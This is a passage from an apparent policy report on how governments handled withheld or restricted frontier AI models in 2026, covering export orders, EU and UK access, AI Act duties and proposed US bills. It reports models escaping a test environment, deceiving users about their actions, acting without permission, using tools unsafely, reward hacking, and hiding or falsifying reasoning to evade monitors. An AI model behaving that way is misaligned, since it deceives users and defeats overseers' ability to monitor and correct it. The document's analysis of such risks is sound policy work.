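The delay harmed OpenAI less than its length suggests, because most of its customers had never had access to GPT-5.6. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, lost a product that some had already built into their own, and one of them sued. Some early testers of GPT-5.6 did lose access. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, complained on X that he was one of them.

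OpenAI also kept some control over the outcome. It could prepare the launch, improve its safeguards and tell customers roughly when to expect the models, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice and no agreed way to get the order lifted. This is an argument for reviewing models before release instead of recalling them afterwards, even if the review of GPT-5.6 was unnecessary.

The case suggests that a developer cannot avoid restriction by playing down the danger. OpenAI had mocked Anthropic's warnings, rated its own model below the highest risk level and argued for broad access, but officials still restricted the model because of what it could do. OpenAI did get milder treatment, but one case is not enough to tell whether this was due to its softer language, its better relations with the administration, its month of briefings or the fact that nobody had publicised a way around GPT-5.6's safeguards.

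Anthropic's warnings may still have affected OpenAI indirectly. The source who explained the request compared OpenAI's model with Mythos, and Anthropic had done more than anyone to make Mythos known as dangerous. But officials could also judge Mythos Preview from the National Security Agency's own use of it, and OpenAI encouraged the comparison by advertising Sol's results alongside Mythos Preview's.

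### Later releases

In August, OpenAI paused some work on its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical threshold, a higher rating than GPT-5.6's and one it had never given a model before.

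OpenAI still released Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, on September 3, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the same timetable and reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The company kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

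OpenAI presented these limits as its own decision. They were closer to its arrangements for GPT-5.5 than to the June preview, since the company chose who got the extra abilities and everyone else could expect a safeguarded version within days. Later in September, it also pulled a planned successor, GPT-6.1, amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

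There are no known reports that Astra faced a tighter public restriction than GPT-5.6, as would be expected if officials treated models according to their developers' descriptions. One likely reason is that the government finished its review framework in August, so officials may have tested Astra privately and settled any concerns before OpenAI announced a date. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the framework is secret.

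There are also no known reports of a government-approved customer list for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. June's open, customer-by-customer approval therefore looks like a stopgap that lasted thirteen days. Early government access may well have continued, since Anthropic had promised it and the framework provides for it. But a developer that now delays or changes a model after a private review has no duty to tell the public why.

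## Governments outside the United States seek access

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 to keep it from attackers, it also denied access to most of the world's governments. The model had found flaws in operating systems and browsers that European banks and hospitals use, but most of the organisations allowed to search for more with it were American. Foreign governments could not buy the model, and they could not easily regulate it because nobody was selling it in their territory. They had to ask Anthropic for access, and from late April the White House also wanted a say in who used the model.

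### Britain's early look

The United Kingdom was in a better position because AISI had tested Mythos Preview before the partners received it. On April 15, eight days after the announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to British business leaders. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks had so far depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new models could do work that used to require such expertise. They named Mythos and cited AISI's tests.

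Bessent and Powell had probably relied mostly on Anthropic's briefings when they warned the American banks. The British ministers could cite measurements by their own testers, whose findings were more limited than Anthropic's claims.

Other British bodies followed with advice. In a letter to the Financial Times, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to improve their basic security, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's guidance on frontier AI and would contact them to check their progress. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on May 11 that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risks and planning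 meetings to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges.

Early access therefore gave the British government knowledge and gave its warnings some authority. To make British systems safer, somebody still had to find and repair the flaws in the country's software.

### The Commission asks for Mythos

The EU had nothing comparable. Semafor noted that the first group of organisations included no EU-based bodies. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

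Europeans still had some protection, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, users everywhere can install the fix. But the partners searched their own products and the open-source code they cared about, and they had little reason to examine software that only a European bank or power company used.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed" once its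 enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to be in San Francisco on May 28 to ask for the model. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1. The offer was not yet a final agreement, though some outlets treated it as one. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) quoted an ENISA spokesperson as saying that "the conditions are still being agreed", and a source quoted by Agence Europe said the two sides still had to work out how ENISA could use the model securely.

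### The June order and the argument about dependence

Eleven days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) identified two of them, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American. The article described ENISA as cut off, but ENISA had probably never had working access. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the Commission confirmed on July 1 that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

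American customers also lost both models, so the order put allies at a noticeable disadvantage only when access returned and US organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

The terms for lifting the controls also mattered to allies. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A European company building a product on Fable 5 therefore depended on an arrangement between Anthropic and the US government over which it had no say.

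Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called the cut-off a further step towards normalising such interruptions, and proposed ways to make Europe more digitally autonomous while keeping it open. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, had raised a related concern a month earlier in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that Anthropic's own choice of partners created a "bottleneck" for access to a powerful technology even without any action by Washington.

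The order is good evidence for the lawmakers' basic point. Until June, Europeans could only speculate that the US government might switch off a commercial AI model, but then they learned it could happen in an evening. How they should respond is less clear. A European developer could in principle build a model as capable as Mythos, but the French or German government would then have to decide who could use it, and other countries would have the same complaint.

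Open-weight models address the risk of a kill switch more directly, because a European bank that relied on them would be safe from a sudden shutdown. But many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, so the bank would still depend on foreign developers for each new version. Attackers can also get the same model, which Anthropic was trying to avoid.

### What EU law requires of a withheld model

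The EU appeared to have a stronger option than negotiating. Its AI Act imposes special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Models qualify mainly because of the computing power used to train them, but the Commission can also add models based on what they can do. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw little doubt that Mythos Preview qualified, since the act names offensive hacking abilities as a relevant risk.

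The timing of the act's duties is a problem when a model is withheld from Europe. The act's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic signed, explains how to comply. Under the code, a developer must finish a full assessment of systemic risks, and of its measures against them, two weeks before placing the model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A developer that withholds the model from Europe has no launch date from which to set that deadline.

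CMS considered two ways the act might still have applied in the spring. First, the act also covers cases where people in the EU use a system's output, but it is unclear whether that includes an attacker elsewhere using a model blocked in the EU to break into a European computer. Second, Project Glasswing might not have counted as research. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption.

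That second conclusion is open to challenge. Glasswing's members used the model on real products and were due to pay for it once their credits ran out. Under the act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts as putting it on the market, whether or not anyone pays. If European companies joined on those terms, the Commission could argue that the duties applied. That argument would become stronger as Anthropic gave Europeans more access, so a cautious developer has a reason to leave them out. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason in April.

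Anthropic sold Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, worldwide. Even if the act did not cover Mythos 5 on its own, the company would have found it hard to argue that the Commission could not examine the shared model.

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until August 2. It could then evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It could also fine a developer for refusing to hand over a model for evaluation. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

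### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On September 10, Regnier announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the access, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than three months after the offer to ENISA. The agency had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that the Commission had not explained whether political pressure led to the agreement, and that nobody had disclosed which version of Mythos 5 the agency was testing. Testing a version with strong safeguards would reveal much less about what the model could do.

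The new powers may have helped, since access came less than six weeks after they took effect. But the US had lifted its export controls on June 30, which removed another obstacle, and Anthropic had made its offer before either event. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and does not enforce the AI Act, which is the job of the Commission's AI Office. Regnier's description sounds like a voluntary arrangement, and no report suggests that the Commission formally demanded the model.

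The next day Regnier took a harder line. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems, the spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced any such measure, but Virkkunen confirmed in October that the AI Office had sent developers formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the act's enforcement.

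*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews' finding that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Lawyers replied that the incidents happened during testing, which the act's research exemption covers. The same exemption might have covered Mythos Preview in April, so the EU's powers are least certain when a developer has a dangerous model but has not yet sold it.

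### Washington asks to test first

Britain's privileged position lasted until September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations without giving it to AISI. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

On September 24, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported an explanation in Politico: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

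Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it had not previously stopped AISI from testing Anthropic's models before release.

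There is a reasonable case for the US government reviewing an American model first, since its agencies have the most American systems to protect. But unlike an ordinary partner, a testing institute does not need the model for long, and nothing in the reports suggests that AISI had leaked or misused one. The delay also had drawbacks outside Britain, because AISI had published the most detailed independent tests of Mythos Preview, while CAISI's agreements with developers do not provide for making its findings public.

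On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarised the story, which credited the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when The Straits Times carried its report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the public explanation for the reversal comes from the British side, which had asked for it.

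By then European governments had announced a good deal more than they had put into effect.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| UK ministers' and regulators' letters to companies | Sent from April; advice and expectations |
| UK briefings for banks, insurers and exchanges | Planned as of May |
| EU powers to evaluate, restrict and fine | In force since August 2 |
| ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 | Under way by September 10 |
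| EU withdrawal or recall of a model | Mentioned as a possibility in September |
| EU information requests to developers | Sent by October |
| Tighter UK rules on reporting AI-related security breaches | Amendments to a bill, planned in October |
| Common international safety standards | UK pledge for its G20 presidency in 2027 |

### What governments could offer

A government that wants access to a withheld model needs something that the developer, or the developer's government, wants, whereas it could simply buy a product on general sale. Britain had AISI, whose tests give Anthropic independent support for its claims and Washington a second opinion. The EU had a large market and, from August, the power to impose fines. Switzerland was also assessing the risks of Mythos in the spring, according to the OECD's *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*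 (2026), but a country of its size has less to bargain with.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need US government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, respectively. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. If the sources are right, a foreign ministry might do better to lobby the US government, as Narayan apparently did, than to lobby the companies.

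Bargaining of this kind can make governments less useful as critics, because a testing body that depends on the goodwill of a developer and of another country has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Legal powers like the EU's reduce that dependence, but the Commission has yet to show that it can use them on a model that isn't on the EU market.

The developer's bargaining position also weakens over time. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than it had measured through most of 2025. ENISA waited five months for access. Had it waited longer, it might have been able to download an open-weight model nearly as good as the one it had first asked for, but so might anyone planning to attack the systems it protects.

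## Models held back because developers doubt they can control them, late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted about the escape online, but the company withheld the model because people might misuse it. In September, OpenAI cancelled a release because of the model's own behavior.

### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

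OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it released at the start of September, in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal broke the news that the company was scrapping the launch (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

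Neither fault requires a malicious user, and each makes the other worse. If someone asks such a model to repair a program, it might also change something on another company's service and leave that change out of its report.

OpenAI gave up releasing a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra also came a day before the company's annual developer conference, as AFP noted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The New York Times separately reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. But OpenAI is not known to have published the test results, so the details come mainly from Jain's interview.

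Jain's complaint was that the model was not reliable enough, not that it was too powerful to control. OpenAI intended to improve the safety of later models that it expected to be more capable still. It kept releasing other models in the series, and on October 26 it published a safety report on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The next Astra came on November 17, with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

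The replacement also had some trouble with honesty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety findings. The new model was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI made this comparison with the September model, not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much the replacement improved on the cancelled model, or how much deception OpenAI considers too much to release.

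Before this, OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model after a break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. That model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the break-in, along with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it also delayed model development, pausing some training for two weeks after the incident while it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, restarting one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

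### What insiders told Axios

Two months after the cancellation, the worry appeared to extend well beyond one unreliable model. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed people, inside and outside the companies, who were familiar with the internal debates.

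These sources described models far more powerful than any on sale, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They gave two main reasons. The first was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. If cheating earns a higher score, a more capable model gets better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around its safety limits. The second was that developers had long relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

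The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, others wanted to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. One version of the headline nevertheless read "models too powerful to ever release". In the most alarming quotation, also about the future, a researcher warned that if developers made models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

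An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson wrote that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and cited a delay in a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training. In the remarks Mills quoted, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied the central claim.

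On November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He added that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay. His statement confirms that Anthropic slowed down, but not that it has a model it cannot control. Outsiders still do not know which models the sources meant, what happened in the tests, or how many employees share the fear.

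### Why this is harder to check than hacking

When Anthropic reported the flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers could see it in the code. AISI could set its own hacking tasks for Mythos Preview and count how many the model completed, and a single success was enough to show that it had the skill.

Whether people can control a model depends on how it behaves in many situations, most of them untested. Suppose a model seriously deceives its user once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations has about a 97% chance of missing this, yet a service with millions of users would produce such cases every day. Testers can publish records showing that a model has misbehaved, but they can't use such records to show that it will keep behaving well.

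Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, so its good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Monitoring the model's written reasoning also helps less than it did. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra-class models "could evade" this monitoring "under adversarial conditions". The finding came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. The company still concluded that it needed auditing methods that do not depend on written reasoning alone.

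Access is a further obstacle. Customers and independent researchers could test GPT-6.2 Astra after its release, but they cannot test GPT-6.1 Astra or the models that worried Axios' sources. A testing body could examine a withheld model, but someone would have to persuade or compel the developer to allow it. Such testing can reveal problems. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes misaligned behaviour that AISI found.

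### Why vetting users does not solve it

Anthropic's list of partners and OpenAI's identity checks were meant to keep a dangerous skill away from people with bad intentions. They don't make a model ask permission or report honestly. A vetted hospital or power company may be at greater risk than an ordinary customer, because it is likely to give the model passwords and access to important systems.

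Restricting access still helps a little, because having fewer users leaves fewer occasions for something to go wrong and lets the developer watch each user more closely. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The developer's own staff still use the model, often before anyone else does. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with a version of Claude that the public could not use. Developers also use such models to write code and do AI research, which gives a model that oversteps its instructions a chance to affect its successors.

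The more relevant precautions limit the model itself, regardless of who the customer is. A developer can isolate the model from the internet, restrict which tools it may use without approval, or delay training until monitoring is good enough.

### The appeals of November 30

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on November 30, within hours of one another. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described the companies as "begging" for someone to slow them down, though the three were asking for rather different things.

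In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work in the company with access like an employee's and could examine a model that never goes on sale. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

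The speed limit also applies inside the company. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better version of itself without human guidance. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei suggested legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that he wanted the government to be able to block training as well as releases. In June, he had asked for a government power over releases. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days. A company that waits by itself gives its competitors an advantage, and Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

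Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because the technology has great benefits. Amodei still thought it possible to build AI safely and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, addressed the other developers and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that the limits change over time and that a developer show it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

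OpenAI's argument goes further than the reason for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. It warned that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", so a developer might have to hold back a model that had passed every test of honesty. The proposal's weakness is that it sets no actual limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards could delay a model, but how strict the duty is depends on who judges the demonstration. OpenAI also referred to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Perplexity can show that a model has become more capable, but not whether anyone can control it.

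Google DeepMind's appeal was the least detailed. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chair, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies could afford.

### The political response

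The review framework that followed Trump's June order is poorly suited to these fears because its threshold measures only hacking ability. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had already called for a slower pace, and other industry leaders had backed the idea. The administration favoured letting companies regulate themselves, and on September 29 the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. By early December the administration's Super Intelligence Force had gone somewhat further, giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

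Congress had not passed a law by then. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would have let the government block models but also overridden state AI laws. OpenAI was the most supportive developer, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement among members of Congress. The main bills on advanced AI at the start of December were more demanding.

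| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | Outlaws superintelligence and pauses advanced development |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets officials limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
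| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Relies on independent evaluators, with no binding federal safety standards |

The last three would all let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act best addresses the fear of losing control, because its evaluators would test models before both internal use and release. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues considered that a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

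Senator Sanders clearly relies on warnings from inside the industry. After the Axios report, he wrote that the people creating AI feared it "could soon escape their own control" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). But Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill in September, so the Axios report cannot have prompted it. For the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, the known links to the developers are timing and content. The SAFE draft appeared in the week of the appeals and includes embedded evaluators and control over the pace of development, both of which Amodei wanted, but this doesn't show that its sponsors relied on his word. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills on AI kill switches were also waiting in committee. It is unclear whether the sponsors of one, the AI Kill Switch Act, cite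 developers' warnings.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party sees the speed of AI development as a reason to act. Some Democratic senators wanted action before then. Mark Kelly cited the alarm "inside AI companies" and asked for independent examiners there immediately, and Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. The senators have not agreed on how far to go. Kelly wants safeguards and inspections, but Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, wants advanced AI development to stop.

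## What the cases show about statements and government action

Senators Sanders and Kelly both cited fears from inside the AI industry when they called for action. In June, critics of Anthropic had drawn a more direct connection between the company's statements and government action. Kahn quoted the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that the company's staff "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". If officials act on such statements, restrictions should follow alarming ones but not calm ones. The five main cases allow a rough test of this.

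| Case | What the developer said | Evidence | Who got access | What officials did | Did officials cite the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might misuse it for fake news, spam and impersonation | Writing samples; no test of misuse at launch | Everyone for small versions, partners for larger ones, everyone by November | Held a hearing on fake media | No; nobody named the model at the hearing |
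| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It outdoes nearly everyone at exploiting flaws | Real flaws and exploits; AISI's tests | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Warned banks, opposed wider access, set up voluntary reviews | In part; Hassett mentioned Anthropic holding the model back |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Fable 5 is safe enough to sell, though some jailbreaks are likely | Tests of safeguards; Amazon's bypass | The public for Fable 5, partners for Mythos 5 | Required an export licence | Sacks did, a day later; no known citation in the letter |
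| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | High hacking risk, but below the top rating | OpenAI's tests, then CAISI's | About 20 companies for 13 days, then everyone | Asked for a limited launch | No; a source compared the model with Mythos |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Too deceptive, and too ready to act without permission | Internal tests, unpublished | No known outside users | No known action on this model | No |

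Governments did not act more strictly when companies gave stronger warnings. Anthropic gave its most detailed warning in April, and for two months officials responded with briefings, objections and a voluntary scheme. Their only binding order applied to a product that the company was defending as safe enough to sell.

### Three routes from a statement to a decision

Officials can learn from a developer's statement that an AI model has an ability they did not know about. They can cite the statement to justify a decision, whatever their real reason. They can also use it as a template for rules, by copying a procedure that a company already uses.

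The April 7 bank meeting is the best example of officials learning from a developer, since they had probably relied on Anthropic's briefings. They did not depend on the company for long, because the NSA was soon using Mythos Preview itself. OpenAI informed the government about GPT-5.6 mostly by showing it the model. Officials asked for a limited launch before the public announcement and system card came out, so those documents cannot have prompted the request.

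The Fable 5 order is the clearest case of a developer's statements being used to justify government action. Sacks defended the order by pointing to Anthropic's warnings. But Girnus's phrase "legal predicate" overstates their role, because neither of the legal grounds that Lutnick reportedly cited requires a developer to have called its product dangerous. The warnings made the order easier to defend in public, but the evidence that they caused it is weak.

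The strongest written evidence is for the third route, in which companies' procedures become rules. California's SB 53 is a 2025 law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In its opening findings, the legislature said that the major developers had already made it an "industry best practice" to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Because not all developers reported enough, the legislature made such frameworks compulsory for the largest. New York's legislature used almost the same words in its own act.

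The link is weaker for Trump's June 2 order, which resembles Project Glasswing but doesn't mention it, and for the embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI draft. Still, lawmakers seem to borrow more readily from a company's procedures than from its warnings. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was also a procedure, and Clark described it to Congress, but no rule is known to have been copied from it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 as tests

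The GPT-2 case shows that a developer's alarm is not enough to make governments act. OpenAI's warning made headlines, but officials left the release entirely to the company. The case is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI had asked governments to monitor the technology, not to restrict it, and the danger was cheap fake text rather than break-ins at banks. The United States also had no public body for testing advanced models in 2019. A stronger warning about the same model might not have led to more action, because officials would still have had little to act on.

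The GPT-5.6 case shows that a developer can face restrictions without raising an alarm itself. But by the time officials asked OpenAI for a limited launch, Anthropic had spent eleven weeks telling them and the public what such models could do. The case therefore cannot show that officials would have restricted GPT-5.6 if no company had raised the alarm. That would require an earlier case, and no model with similar hacking ability came out before April 2026.

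A third comparison is between earlier and later points in Anthropic's own case. The company described its model's hacking skill in much the same way from April 7 onwards, so the description does not explain why officials acted nine weeks later, on June 12. Three other things had changed by then: Anthropic had put a version on public sale, Amazon had found a way past a safeguard, and officials had learned more about the foreign organisations with access.

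### Rival explanations

Amazon's report is the best explanation for the timing of the order, which came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, but it does not explain the order's severity. By most accounts, the report described little that weaker models could not do. Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call.

The models' hacking ability explains more of the pattern. Officials restricted the three models they considered most dangerous at hacking, and the two companies that made them had described them very differently. A minor bypass would also worry officials much more if they believed it might lead to Mythos 5's full abilities. But Mythos Preview had similar abilities in April and officials did not order Anthropic to withdraw it, so the explanation must also include other factors, such as the move to public sale.

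Officials' own testing is harder to assess because they have published little of it. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the US government was among those who had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If so, officials let the launch go ahead after those tests, which suggests that the tests did not prompt the order. Kessler's "evaluation of the risks" may have come later. For GPT-5.6, testing affected the length of the delay, since OpenAI waited for CAISI to finish.

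A court ruling after the order gave some support to the feud with Anthropic as an explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute and violated its free speech rights. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The August ruling makes it easier to believe that officials would punish the company, but it concerned a different decision. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel and still faced a restriction two weeks later. The feud might explain why Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice while OpenAI got a request, but it does not explain well why the government restricted models at all.

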